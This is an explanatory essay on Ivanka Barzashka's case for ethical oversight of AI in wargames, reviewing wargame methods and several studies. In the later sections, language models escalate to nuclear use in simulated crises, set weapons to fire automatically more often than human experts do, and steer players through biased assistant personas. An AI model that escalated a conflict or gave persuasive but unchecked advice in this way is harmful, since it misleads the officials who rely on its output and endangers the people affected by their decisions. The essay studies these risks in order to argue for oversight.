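# Ivanka Barzashka on AI in wargames and the need for ethical oversight

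## Wargames as research, and the standards Barzashka proposed before the AI debate

Ivanka Barzashka is a researcher on strategy and nuclear risk. She was the founding director of the Wargaming Network at King's College London and later co-founder and chief executive of Strand Analytica, a defence technology company. In December 2023 she argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that combining artificial intelligence with wargames could help states deter or win future wars, but is dangerous without ethical standards, accountability and oversight.

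Barzashka's concern about wargaming standards came before her concern about AI. She had been directing wargames since at least 2017, and with or without computers, they raise the awkward question of what anyone learns when people play out a war around a table, and how an outsider would know.

### What a wargame is and who takes part

Philip Sabin, a professor of strategic studies who founded the Network with Barzashka and three colleagues, defined a wargame in King's College London's *Wargaming marches towards the mainstream* (2018) as "a simulation of conflict without the actual use of force". American joint doctrine adds that people make decisions and then have to respond to the consequences, which is the most important element for research. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used the doctrinal definition in its report *Defense Analysis*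 (2023). It distinguished wargames, which move no forces and are about how people decide, from military exercises, which move real forces and equipment, and from modelling and simulation, which mostly yield numbers.

Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026) describes how one recent game about Russia and NATO worked. Three people played the Kremlin, nine played the German federal government, and one each played the NATO secretary general, the president of the European Commission, the US secretary of state and the Polish prime minister. They sat in separate rooms and gave their orders to moderators. Each round represented a set period of time, and the sides moved simultaneously. Referees then used a strict rulebook to decide the results. For instance, if Russia mined the Polish border, Polish troops could not cross it unimpeded in the next round.

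Adjudication, the referees' part of the work, means deciding the results of the players' moves, whether by rules, a human umpire or a machine. Games differ a good deal in how much they leave to the umpire. In *Where the army does not use AI*, Kayser-Bril describes the looser kind, in which an arbiter with extensive military knowledge decides how a player's action turns out.

Besides players and an umpire, a wargame has a sponsor, which commissions the game, generally pays for it and may act on its findings. According to GAO, a Pentagon sponsor either runs the game with its own staff or uses a provider, which may be another military organisation, a federally funded research centre or a contractor. The provider designs and runs the game, analyses the results and writes a report, which the sponsor may use as it sees fit. Within the provider's team, a designer builds the scenario, roles and rules,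 and an analyst plans what data to collect and works out what conclusions they support. In Britain, the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* pairs a lead designer with a lead analyst from the design stage on, because the need for data should drive the design "and not vice versa".

NATO's wargaming handbook distinguishes two kinds of game by who gains the insight. In a learning game, the players do. In an analytical wargame, someone else, usually the sponsor, gains insight from the players' decisions. The two kinds can look identical to an observer, but mistakes have different consequences in each. Sabin, writing for the German defence institute GIDS (2021), praised wargames as a "safe to fail" environment. That is true for students, who can learn from losing a battle, but an error in an analytical game can end up in a war plan or a budget.

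### Barzashka's NATO–Russia games

Barzashka's own games were analytical. In May 2017 and February 2018 she directed two unclassified gaming events at the UK Defence Academy. They were the experimental part of a three-year project that the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded. The original purpose was to examine missile defence and nuclear risk. According to King's College London, the researchers pitted teams with American, NATO and Russian perspectives against each other in two settings, the Baltics in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023, amid domestic turmoil. The players had experience of policymaking and deep knowledge of military strategy and operations.

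Their informed decisions nevertheless "produced surprising outcomes", according to the invitation to the final report's presentation. Barzashka presented the results at Oxford. The notice for the talk, University of Oxford's *Gaming integrated deterrence and defence*, advertised "evidence-based propositions on nuclear risk, deterrence and escalation" and a new strategic wargaming method whose design Barzashka had led.

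The modest word "propositions" is the right one, because two events can show that experienced people in a particular crisis may take a path nobody had planned for, but not how often they would take it. To learn from the surprise, an analyst needs a record of what each team knew, what it ordered and why, and how the umpires ruled, since a startling ending may come from the players, the scenario or one questionable ruling. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a year before the date of the Ukrainian scenario, neither confirms nor refutes the game. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' doctrine centre, lists "a forecasting tool" among the things a wargame is not.

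Barzashka helped raise demand for wargames in 2020 while warning that the methods had not kept up with it. In King's College London's *Wargaming to inform UK and NATO defence and security policy* (2020), she said that wargaming methods could help develop and test theories of how a state might succeed in a conflict, but that they were "currently underdeveloped". In the same year she told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the government should consider fundamental changes to how it analyses strategic problems. Parliament drew on her evidence in its recommendations and asked the government to explain, among other things, what part its Defence Wargaming Centre would play.

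### Why outsiders struggle to check the findings

Part of the difficulty is that large games are hardly ever repeated with the same scenario and starting conditions. Each takes months to prepare and ties up senior people for days, so sponsors seldom pay for a second run. Without repetition, researchers can't tell a pattern from an accident. Some have instead built small games that they can run many times. Lakkaraju and Reddie, in a talk for the Connections UK conference, described SIGNAL, a board game about conflict between nuclear-armed states. Their team ran it 44 times at three events: 15 times in one day at Berkeley in December 2018, 17 times two days later with members of a professional network on nuclear issues, and 12 times at King's in April 2019, with Barzashka's Network as host. This approach had drawbacks. The players were different from those in large games, and some at Berkeley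 and King's were students. Players also took their own notes, which the designers acknowledged could contain mistakes.

The choice of players matters because a wargame's findings depend on the decisions they make. PolicyEd, a policy education site, lists players whose expertise and demographics mirror those of real decision-makers as one quality of a good analytical game. Such players are hard to find for a game about the Kremlin, and a Western specialist playing a Russian president will act on a Western theory of Russia.

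Design can matter as much. In the 1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built Cold War games and got opposite results. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces the difference to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. That is plausible, but the groups also differed in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design. In either case, a sponsor who had seen only one of the games would have come away with a confident and possibly wrong idea of how nuclear crises go.

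Secrecy hides most of the evidence. GAO notes that Pentagon wargames usually take place in secure facilities because they are classified, so an outside scholar cannot read the moves and may not learn that the game took place. Results that do become public may have been released for a purpose. According to PolicyEd, organisations have changed rules to influence outcomes and leaked results when it suited them, and the French handbook describes a wargame as also "an instrument of influence and communication". Outright manipulation may not be the main problem. In the podcast *Can War Games Predict Wars?*, Schneider and Kofman (2026) discuss why games so often confirm what their sponsors already believe. This can happen without anyone cheating, because the sponsor sets the question and funds the game.

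### From vogue to science

Barzashka published two articles on the problem in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2019. The title of the first, "Wargaming: How to Turn Vogue into Science", summarises her aim. Wargaming was already in vogue. In 2015 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense had issued memoranda to revive it, and the Pentagon later created a dedicated fund and a repository for the results.

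The second article, *Five theoretical challenges for analytical wargaming* (2019), granted that practitioners had made good progress with technique but argued that analytical wargaming still lacked theory. Barzashka set out five challenges about "what we can know and how we can know through wargaming". The first was purpose, which determines what would count as evidence. A sponsor looking for possibilities that its staff have overlooked may need only one run, but testing whether a new weapon makes escalation more likely requires comparable games with and without the weapon, because the question is about cause and effect. An article in Lawfare complains that designers mostly build wargames as descriptive or correlational studies, while policymakers draw causal conclusions from them.

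Other wargamers were independently reaching a similar view. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019) recounts how a group of practitioners began with five typical failures from an essay by a Professor Rubel, expanded the list fourfold and settled on 21 failures in five groups. They then concluded that their method, remembering games that had gone wrong and extrapolating from them, had no theoretical basis. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer wrote in *Wargaming as a Methodology* (2021) that the guild-like communities around wargames had often resisted advances in social science.

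The guild has a reasonable case against standard methods, but a much weaker one against standard records. According to the French handbook, a wargame cannot reproduce the same results at all, and Pentagon officials told GAO that a "one size fits all" approach would limit what games can do. If every game is a one-off conversation among experts, laboratory standards are the wrong ones. But historians cannot rerun a war either, and they still have to show their documents. A game that nobody can repeat needs a fuller account of its players, rules and rulings than a repeatable game does.

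GAO's report of April 2023 shows that the US Department of Defense, the largest user of wargames, was far from having such a regime. No office in the department was responsible for overseeing all its wargames, some of which were large. One Navy logistics game, which GAO's auditors observed in May 2022, had more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations within the department, as well as international partners. The auditors covered only analytical games. They examined data on games from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, watched games and interviewed officials and providers.

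The auditors found quality guidance and identified 13 principles that different Pentagon organisations had in common. But the department had not assessed the risks of relying on outside providers, who bring advantages and drawbacks in expertise, independence and access to information. Staff faced barriers to accessing data from past games, and organisations did not share information about upcoming ones. GAO also found that none of the five military services had set standard education or qualifications for the people who run wargames. It made ten recommendations, including that the department assess its use of internal and external providers, develop better ways to manage wargame data and share information about future games, and weigh the costs and benefits of standard education and qualifications. The department agreed with the recommendations.

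These administrative remedies would mainly help people inside the department who already hold a clearance. They also don't address how far to rely on a good game's results. Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Gordon (2023), in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, that the department should be cautious about using wargames alone to argue for a concept or capability, and should always pair their results with other research.

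### The people in the game

GAO's three questions covered the scope of wargaming, the use of providers and the quality of games, but not how wargames affect their players. That subject had come up two years earlier at Connections US, an annual conference of wargamers. The US Army's Command and General Staff College hosted the June 2021 meeting online, under the theme "Ethics and Wargaming". Barzashka spoke there as managing director of the King's Network, alongside its academic director, David Banks. According to his King's College London profile, Banks studies the standards for judging wargames as a research method.

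*Security Studies Academics Outline New Wargaming Integrity and Ethics Standards* (2021), the college's account of the talk, describes how the two divided the subject. Barzashka covered research integrity, which means conducting research honestly and documenting it so that others can check it and judge its findings. She called for more fundamental research on analytical wargaming and more opportunities to study it and publish. Publication matters because wargaming developed in small, mostly closed military circles and has few outside readers to catch its errors. Although the headline calls the standards new, Barzashka wanted wargamers to understand and apply the principles of integrity and ethics that universities already have, and to take "action when behaviours fall short". Taking such action is the hardest part to carry over to wargaming, because a university can investigate its own lecturers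 but has no such power over a contractor running a classified game for a ministry.

Banks said that instructors often regard educational games as fun and good for team spirit, and fail to consider the ethical issues they may raise. He gave the example of requiring university students to take part in immersive games that represent conflict. Unlike volunteers in a laboratory study, who can usually walk out, students on a compulsory course may not feel able to leave because their marks are at stake. Their teacher may also not know which of them have lived through a war.

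There is evidence that immersion can affect players after a game ends. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes lasting effects on the RAND players, who had to take responsibility for decisions with catastrophic consequences. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and contributed to a turn in US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. The British Hub's framework now includes an assessment for "vicarious trauma" at the design stage.

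Banks's example was students, but the reasoning extends to officers, who play under orders and in front of colleagues and superiors. Aggie Hirst, another founder of the Network, studies how the US military uses games for teaching and training. According to *King's Scholarship*, the notice for a joint event with Barzashka, she argues that the military uses the absorbed "flow state" of play to instil doctrine and build mental and physical muscle memory in service members. Some soldiers might welcome this, but they can hardly consent to an effect that nobody has mentioned. Performance in wargames may soon affect careers as well. PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 24 November 2026* (2026) reports on an article by Thomas Nagle about a proposed Pentagon evaluation that would use wargames to assess senior officers.

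Universities usually rely on ethics review, in which people independent of a study examine it for potential harm to participants and others, typically before it starts. This is separate from research integrity, which concerns whether the findings are sound. A wargame with a biased scenario or an umpire who favours one side can produce a worthless finding even if it treats its players impeccably. Players may also be pressured into taking part and leave distressed, even when the finding is sound and important.

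The two aims sometimes conflict. PolicyEd's first requirement for a good analytical game is that players find it believable enough to act as they would in life, but the more believable a game is, the more harm it can do. Records raise a similar problem. An outsider checking a finding wants to know who argued for what, and why, but an official who argued for a nuclear strike during a game may have good reasons for not wanting that on file.

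## The argument of December 2023

By late 2023, language models, AI systems trained to produce text, could take on a role in a wargame, write its scenario or rule on the players' moves. On 4 December the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists announced Barzashka's article on the subject, "Wargames & AI: A dangerous mix that needs ethical oversight".

According to the magazine's summary, the strategic advantage comes from combining AI's analytical power with human creativity, provided ethical standards, accountability and oversight are in place. Despite the word "dangerous" in its title, the article is therefore a case for supervised use of AI in wargames, not for a ban.

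The condition has two possible meanings, which call for different overseers. If a game without standards gives wrong answers, the sponsor loses the advantage it paid for and has a selfish reason to insist on standards. But a game might also give its sponsor useful answers while harming the players or making war more likely for everybody else. A sponsor could accept that, so somebody outside would have to impose the standards. The summary's phrase "needed to reap these benefits" appeals to the sponsor's self-interest, while the word "ethical" suggests that other people's interests count too.

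Barzashka was by then chief executive of Strand Analytica. Her author page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists her as chair of the company's board and mentions projects she led for the UK Ministry of Defence's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. A defence technology company may gain if ministries come to believe that AI gives them an edge, and it may also gain from standards that it can meet more easily than its competitors. These possible gains are a reason to want evidence for the promised advantage from people without a commercial interest, but they don't make the argument wrong. She had already called for integrity and ethics in wargaming in 2021, when she spoke for a university network and AI was not the subject.

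### Replacing the players or assisting them

Barzashka's other article that month, *Seeking Strategic Advantage* (2023), appeared in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It considers whether AI might replace human-driven wargames altogether, or whether people and machines might share the work, in what the abstract calls "selective human-machine integration", to get "the best of both worlds".

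Replacing human players is attractive because a computer can play the same crisis many times overnight. The idea is much older than language models. Barzashka cited a 1980 RAND overview of a centre for partly automated wargaming, as well as the 2019 paper on a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. But StarCraft has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can improve by playing and seeing who wins. A crisis in the Baltics has neither, so designers can't use a final score to check whether their simulated president behaved like the real one.

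Removing people from a wargame may also defeat part of its purpose. Strategists at RAND in the 1950s rarely discussed ethics, but moral judgement emerged when people physically played the social scientists' Cold War game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* treats that physical play as essential and contrasts it with the computer-based games that soon followed. One set of games at one institute doesn't prove that a machine could never raise a moral objection. But when a language model writes "we cannot do this", no official has discovered, to his own surprise, that he won't give the order.

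The two articles are consistent. In both, strategic advantage comes from combining people and machines, and the Bulletin article adds the conditions. The benefit it describes depends on the RUSI article's second possibility, because a game without people has no human creativity to combine with AI. The harder question is which tasks to hand over. Letting a model summarise the players' discussion and letting it decide who won the battle are both "integration", but a mistake in the summary is easy to check against a recording, while a mistake in the ruling affects what the players do next.

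### Distorted findings

AI could make a wargame dangerous in at least three ways, none of them entirely new. It could distort the game's findings, encourage people to trust them too much, or carry errors into real decisions.

Human designers already distort wargame findings, often through the starting scenario. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a crisis game that China always wins because it begins with the Chinese Communist Party committed to war and its military fully mobilised, while American forces are out of position and American politicians are prone to division. The article's remedy is more AI, which designers could use to create many different starting scenarios.

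Generating many scenarios would help if they really differed, but a language model could write fifty scenarios with fifty different triggers, all based on the assumption that Chinese leaders want war. Barzashka's RUSI article cites two 2023 papers on hallucination (the tendency of language models to present inventions as fact) and a news report on an AI tool that Amazon scrapped as sexist. Hallucination is often easier to deal with in a wargame than bias, since experts may notice an invented missile but will not notice an assumption about Chinese leaders that they share.

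One system can now do several jobs that used to belong to different people. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a model's language can determine both what an actor attempts and "what becomes simulated reality". Suppose a model has learned to predict that a mobilised army always attacks. It would attack when playing Russia, strike first when playing NATO because it predicts that attack, and accept both moves as reasonable when acting as umpire. In a human game, the umpire might have stopped play and asked the Russian team to explain its attack.

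Running the game more often does not solve this. Each result can be treated as the right answer plus two errors, one that the model makes every time and one that comes from chance. If the runs are independent, averaging them divides the typical chance error by the square root of their number. Going from the 44 runs of the SIGNAL board game to 10,000 runs of an automated game would make the chance error about fifteen times smaller. The error the model makes every time would stay the same size, and the sponsor could mistake agreement among the 10,000 games for accuracy.

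Human players share blind spots too, particularly if they all come from the same ministry, but a designer can invite a sceptic or a retired diplomat who has negotiated with the Russians. Swapping one language model for another may add less variety than it appears to if developers trained both on much the same text.

### Trust and decisions

Overtrust, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, was already a problem before language models. An article in War on the Rocks describes how simulations of large conflicts need assumptions about everything from the enemy's behaviour to the physics of untested systems, many of them hidden in code. The results look precise, and people become overconfident in them.

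Language models probably make this worse in one respect. A conventional simulation might show that a brigade lost 30 per cent of its vehicles without explaining why. A language model will also add a well-written explanation, which may have nothing to do with how it arrived at the figure. An analyst who would have questioned the figure alone may accept it because of the explanation.

The best protection is having something to compare the output with. Defense One (2025) published an argument that AI is relatively sound for running many variations of a well-understood game, or for helping to build a new game about a familiar topic, because people can cross-check the results. This is sensible, but those uses leave out much of what sponsors want to know. The advantage Barzashka describes concerns future wars, and the less a future war resembles anything on record, the less there is to check the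 AI's output against.

Wargames already influence real decisions. GAO found that the Navy planned to use the results of a large logistics game, which GAO auditors watched, to inform planning for a dispersed fleet. The Pentagon uses such results together with exercises and modelling, which gives it some chance of catching a bad one, but that chance falls if the modelling relies on the same AI system or assumptions as the game. A game that takes months to prepare is a poor guide to a crisis that has just begun. An automated game could be ready within a day, but the people receiving its results would then have the least time to question them.

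All three dangers therefore predate AI. AI adds errors that repeat across every role and every run, persuasive but unreliable explanations, and results fast enough to use in a crisis. These are mostly differences of degree, but they are large enough to justify rules that human games have so far managed without.

### What the remedy would have to include

Standards describe acceptable conduct, accountability means that a particular person or body must answer for a failure, and oversight gives somebody the power to examine a game and, if necessary, stop it. The Bulletin's summary does not identify the standards, who would answer for failures, or which body would provide oversight.

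Barzashka's 2021 talk suggests one source of standards, the principles of research integrity and ethics that universities already apply. Another possible source is the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on "ambitious, safe, responsible" AI, which she cited in the RUSI article. But that policy covers AI in defence generally, and the ministry would be overseeing itself if it commissioned a game, applied its own policy to it and then acted on the result.

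Accountability is harder to assign when a wargame uses AI. A contractor might run a game for a ministry in which a language model wrongly rules that a blockade would succeed, leading the ministry to change its plans. The model's developer can say it never offered the system for this purpose, the contractor can say the ministry approved the method, and the ministry can say it relied on the contractor. The most workable arrangement would make the sponsor answer for what it does with a finding. The contractor would have to record which model made each ruling and on what instructions, because otherwise nobody could establish that the blockade ruling was the mistake.

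Oversight also has to include more than ethics review. Ethics reviewers could protect officers who play against a machine, and could ask who will keep the transcripts of how they behaved under pressure, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Ethics review is much less suited to the other problems. A committee can confirm that every player gave consent without learning whether the automated umpire handles logistics correctly. People usually come to overtrust the results, and decide to act on them, after the game and out of the committee's sight.

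A fully automated game has no human participants, so a committee that looks mainly for harm to participants might approve it quickly, even though this kind of game has the fewest people present to notice a mistake. To guard against such mistakes, reviewers would need technical knowledge of the model and the authority to limit how the sponsor uses the results. Matlin focuses on this problem and asks for an auditable safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use, before any game with a language model informs policy.

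## What experiments with AI in wargames show about the risks

When Barzashka's two articles appeared in December 2023, the case that AI could distort a wargame's findings, encourage overtrust and carry errors into real decisions was based mostly on reasoning. Researchers have since run games that test parts of that case. This section considers whether a sponsor who relied on each game's result would have been misled.

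### Experts and language models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had human experts and language models respond to the same crisis in separate games. They say they were the first to compare the two in depth. The 107 human players had backgrounds in academia, intelligence, the armed forces or government, and formed 21 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional 2026 confrontation near Taiwan, in which small Chinese maritime militia vessels were crowding a US carrier group.

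The game had two moves. In the first, the team recommended rules of engagement, including how much freedom to give a new AI weapon that could defend the ships. In the second, the team planned a response after the weapon killed Chinese militia members, which happened regardless of what the team had recommended. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training, and whether China wanted to escalate or keep the status quo, which made eight versions of the crisis.

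The AI games used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. A single model wrote the whole conversation of a six-person team and then the team's choices. Ten invented teams each played all eight versions, making 80 games for each set-up.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose 13 of the 21 available actions. For GPT-4, the same was true of 8 actions. But with only 21 human teams, a fairly large difference could go undetected.

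The remaining actions included some of the most important ones. GPT-3.5 put the weapon on automatic fire more often than the human teams did, and in about 19 more games per hundred than GPT-4 (margin of error 10 to 28). GPT-4 chose more often than the humans to let the AI pick targets while a person decided whether to fire. Suppose a navy had run this game to learn how much control senior officials would hand over to AI. Using GPT-3.5 to play the officials would have led it to expect more willingness to let the weapon fight alone than the human experts showed, and using GPT-4 would have led it to expect more willingness to automate targeting. Each result would have been based on 80 games, and the differences from the human players persisted when the researchers changed the set-up.

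A later version of *Human vs. Machine* added GPT-4o and looked at what teams did after a restrained first move. Human teams turned aggressive in the second move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4's simulated teams and 86 per cent for GPT-4o's. A sponsor who saw only the GPT-4o games would have thought that early restraint lasts about one time in seven, when among the human experts it lasted about one time in three.

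That comparison needs some caution. The humans' margin runs from 50 to 78 per cent and GPT-4o's from 78 to 94, so they just touch. "Aggressive" is also a broad label, which in the second move covers everything except diplomacy and economic incentives, even gathering foreign intelligence. The researchers call the classification subjective.

The models also could not simulate different kinds of people. When Lamparth and colleagues described every team member as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, the teams' choices did not differ significantly. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers stressed in the instructions that they had to reach agreement through discussion, so adding a sceptic would have made little difference.

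Small changes in the instructions, however, had large effects. The president's orders were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. With these orders in the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels in 17 more games per hundred than without them. The first two orders can justify shooting, so this isn't plain disobedience. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. All the human teams had the orders, so nobody knows whether experts would have reacted the same way.

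The comparison with human teams showed that GPT-3.5 tended to choose automatic fire. The researchers published their code and most of their data so that others can check the comparison. The university's ethics board approved the experiments with people, and the players gave informed consent.

### Nuclear crises between language models

Most experiments with AI players have no such human group. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in some form, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and longer games. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played each rival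 six times and itself once.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne had ranked these options on a numerical scale hidden from the models.

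Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The design of the game accounts for some of these figures, though a defence ministry could easily read them as a warning about how nuclear crises unfold.

The scoring rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities earned its full value only after a player had used a nuclear weapon. The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, both leaders read in their briefing that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and in another they read that they would lose their allies if they backed down. A player who makes no concessions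 in such a game may simply be following its incentives.

The 95 per cent figure may also overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action at 450 or higher on the scale as tactical use, but two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats and preparations, so a game could apparently be counted without a detonation.

Even so, the rules did not determine the outcome. Payne points out that the same briefings produced very different behaviour. The best example is a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted the full 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

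For a sponsor choosing an AI adviser, the most worrying result is how differently GPT-5.2 behaved when games had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in only one of the six games without a deadline, and lost to every other model. In the eight games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. Whatever the cause, a sponsor who had tested the model only in games without deadlines would have wrongly approved it as a cautious adviser.

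A side launched all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini did so by choice. The other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2, came from a rule that occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Payne's program recorded each choice separately from its result. If it had kept only the results, an analyst would have blamed the model for the automated umpire's ruling.

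### What such games are evidence of

Panda and Reddie (2026) praised Payne's design in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article in War on the Rocks, but objected to the conclusions other people were drawing from it. Reddie had helped run the SIGNAL board game, and Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, including the reasons for players' decisions, which players can explain in a discussion afterwards. A game between language models produces data about the models, so they call treating it as a substitute for a human wargame a "category error".

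They are right about a sponsor who wants to know what the Kremlin would do. But a ministry that is considering an AI adviser for its crisis staff needs the data about models that Payne collected. Payne also hopes to use simulated players to study human crises, once researchers have calibrated the players against human reasoning. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues starts that calibration, and so far it gives little reason to leave out human players.

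Panda and Reddie also suggest that language models escalate because of the published texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. The training data would therefore contain much more about escalation than about de-escalation.

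*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that points to another cause of escalation. AI players took part in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, over a long-standing border dispute. In the first set-up, the players set their own goals and avoided war, but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third set-up, when Red received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

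They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in the game rather than the models' disposition. But they ran each set-up only a few times, and they say they can't tell which explanation is right. Among other differences from Payne's game, their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. A menu may matter a good deal, because seeing "tactical nuclear strike" on a list every turn reminds players of that option. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the simulated countries in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues also picked from a fixed list of 27 options.

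The two explanations are compatible. An objective may make a model look for a way to win, and its training texts may then steer it towards nuclear weapons. Older evidence suggests that the texts are not the only cause. Lamparth and colleagues recall that early American attempts to replace players with computer models also led to more nuclear use, although those models had not been trained on books about strategy. To separate the causes, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with several models, with and without an objective and with and without a menu. Human teams would have to play it too, because people may also become more aggressive when told to win.

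Until then, a sponsor could get either answer from League and Dawson's game by changing one instruction, perhaps without meaning to. A staff officer who writes "Red seeks to resolve the dispute on its terms" into the briefing may regard it as background, and then report the nuclear war that follows as a finding. Designers can also build in caution. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about the Arctic in which an AI played Russia against a NATO team. The game's designers limited the AI's autonomy and made it weigh trade-offs between its goals and escalation. That may well be a better model of Russia, but any restraint it shows partly reflects the designers' theory of how Russia behaves.

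### How far players rely on the machine

Overtrust can only show up where people and AI work together. Staff of the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, tried such collaboration in a game in April 2025. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how six human players worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis. Each had an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4o and had a personality such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" or "Strategist". In-Q-Tel built the system, so some of the evaluators were judging their own organisation's product.

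The players used their assistants often and were generally receptive to the advice. In a survey afterwards, they rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Everyone who answered agreed that it "seemed accurate". Apparently only four of the six players replied, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

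None of this measures overtrust, because the organisers asked whether the assistants seemed accurate but did not report checking whether they were. The countries in the scenario had fictional names, and the assistants mixed real facts with invented ones. Brennan and colleagues consider invention useful in a wargame and call it "hallucination with purpose". That makes sense for the story, but it meant players could not look up much of what they were told.

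The chat logs hint at a problem, because only one of the six players asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning, and that player had much more experience of writing instructions for AI systems than the others. The other five may have had good reasons not to ask, or the advice may have been sound. The assistants could also steer people without being asked. When a player asked the "Tactician" about Ukraine, its answer covered the long term but directed attention to the immediate situation, as its assigned personality required. In earlier tests, the much smaller model Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when its assigned personality called for something else. A sponsor should therefore not assume that an AI system's bias is always towards war.

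The organisers could measure overtrust without much difficulty by planting errors in some of the assistants' answers and comparing how often players accept the errors with how often they accept correct advice. Players who accept both equally often are not judging the advice. A second group without assistants would show whether the AI had improved the decisions.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its own trial, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played the whole game alone and produced a coherent story but also "critical procedural failures". In the second, people and AI played together, and the AI explained the rules well but made mistakes in applying them. In the third, the designers gave the AI the rules in a more structured format, and it followed them much better. The centre's account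 includes no figures for these results and no measure of how much the players relied on the AI.

The first phase is still informative, because an inattentive sponsor would accept a good story with broken rules. A reader of the final report would see the story, but only someone who checked the moves against the rulebook would see the mistakes. The third phase suggests that designers can fix many such errors once they notice them.

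The best-developed argument that people would not notice is in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, the War on the Rocks article about hidden assumptions in simulations by three professors at the US Naval War College (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025). Their example is deciding whether an aircraft carrier survives a salvo of missiles. Players can ask a human umpire to explain the decision and argue with it, but people often accept a computer model's answer without question, and detailed charts and probabilities make it look more scientific than it is. The professors call this an illusion of precision.

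The illusion grows with the number of assumptions in the model. If a model has twenty independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36 per cent. Adding detail can therefore make a simulation look better while making it less likely to be correct throughout. Compton and colleagues add that players may start trying to beat the algorithm instead of thinking about the enemy, and then take the wrong lessons back to their commands.

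They support this with experience and reasoning, not data, and they may overrate human umpires, since a junior officer will not always argue with an admiral's ruling. They suggest that experts meet before the game, agree on the likely results of common engagements, such as submarines against mines, and put them in tables for the umpires. This avoids some of the difficulty on both sides. Computer models can help to prepare the tables, and there is time to question the numbers before anyone's plan depends on them.

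### From the game to a real decision

Of the three risks, only distorted findings has direct evidence, the strongest of which is the comparison with human experts. The evidence for overtrust is indirect and consists of a few satisfied players, one of whom asked for sources, and a plausible argument from experienced wargamers. None of these studies documents a case of the last risk, that errors in an AI-assisted game will change what a government does. The European Leadership Network's example of Proud Prophet makes that danger credible, but that game took place without AI, and secrecy could hide a modern case for years.

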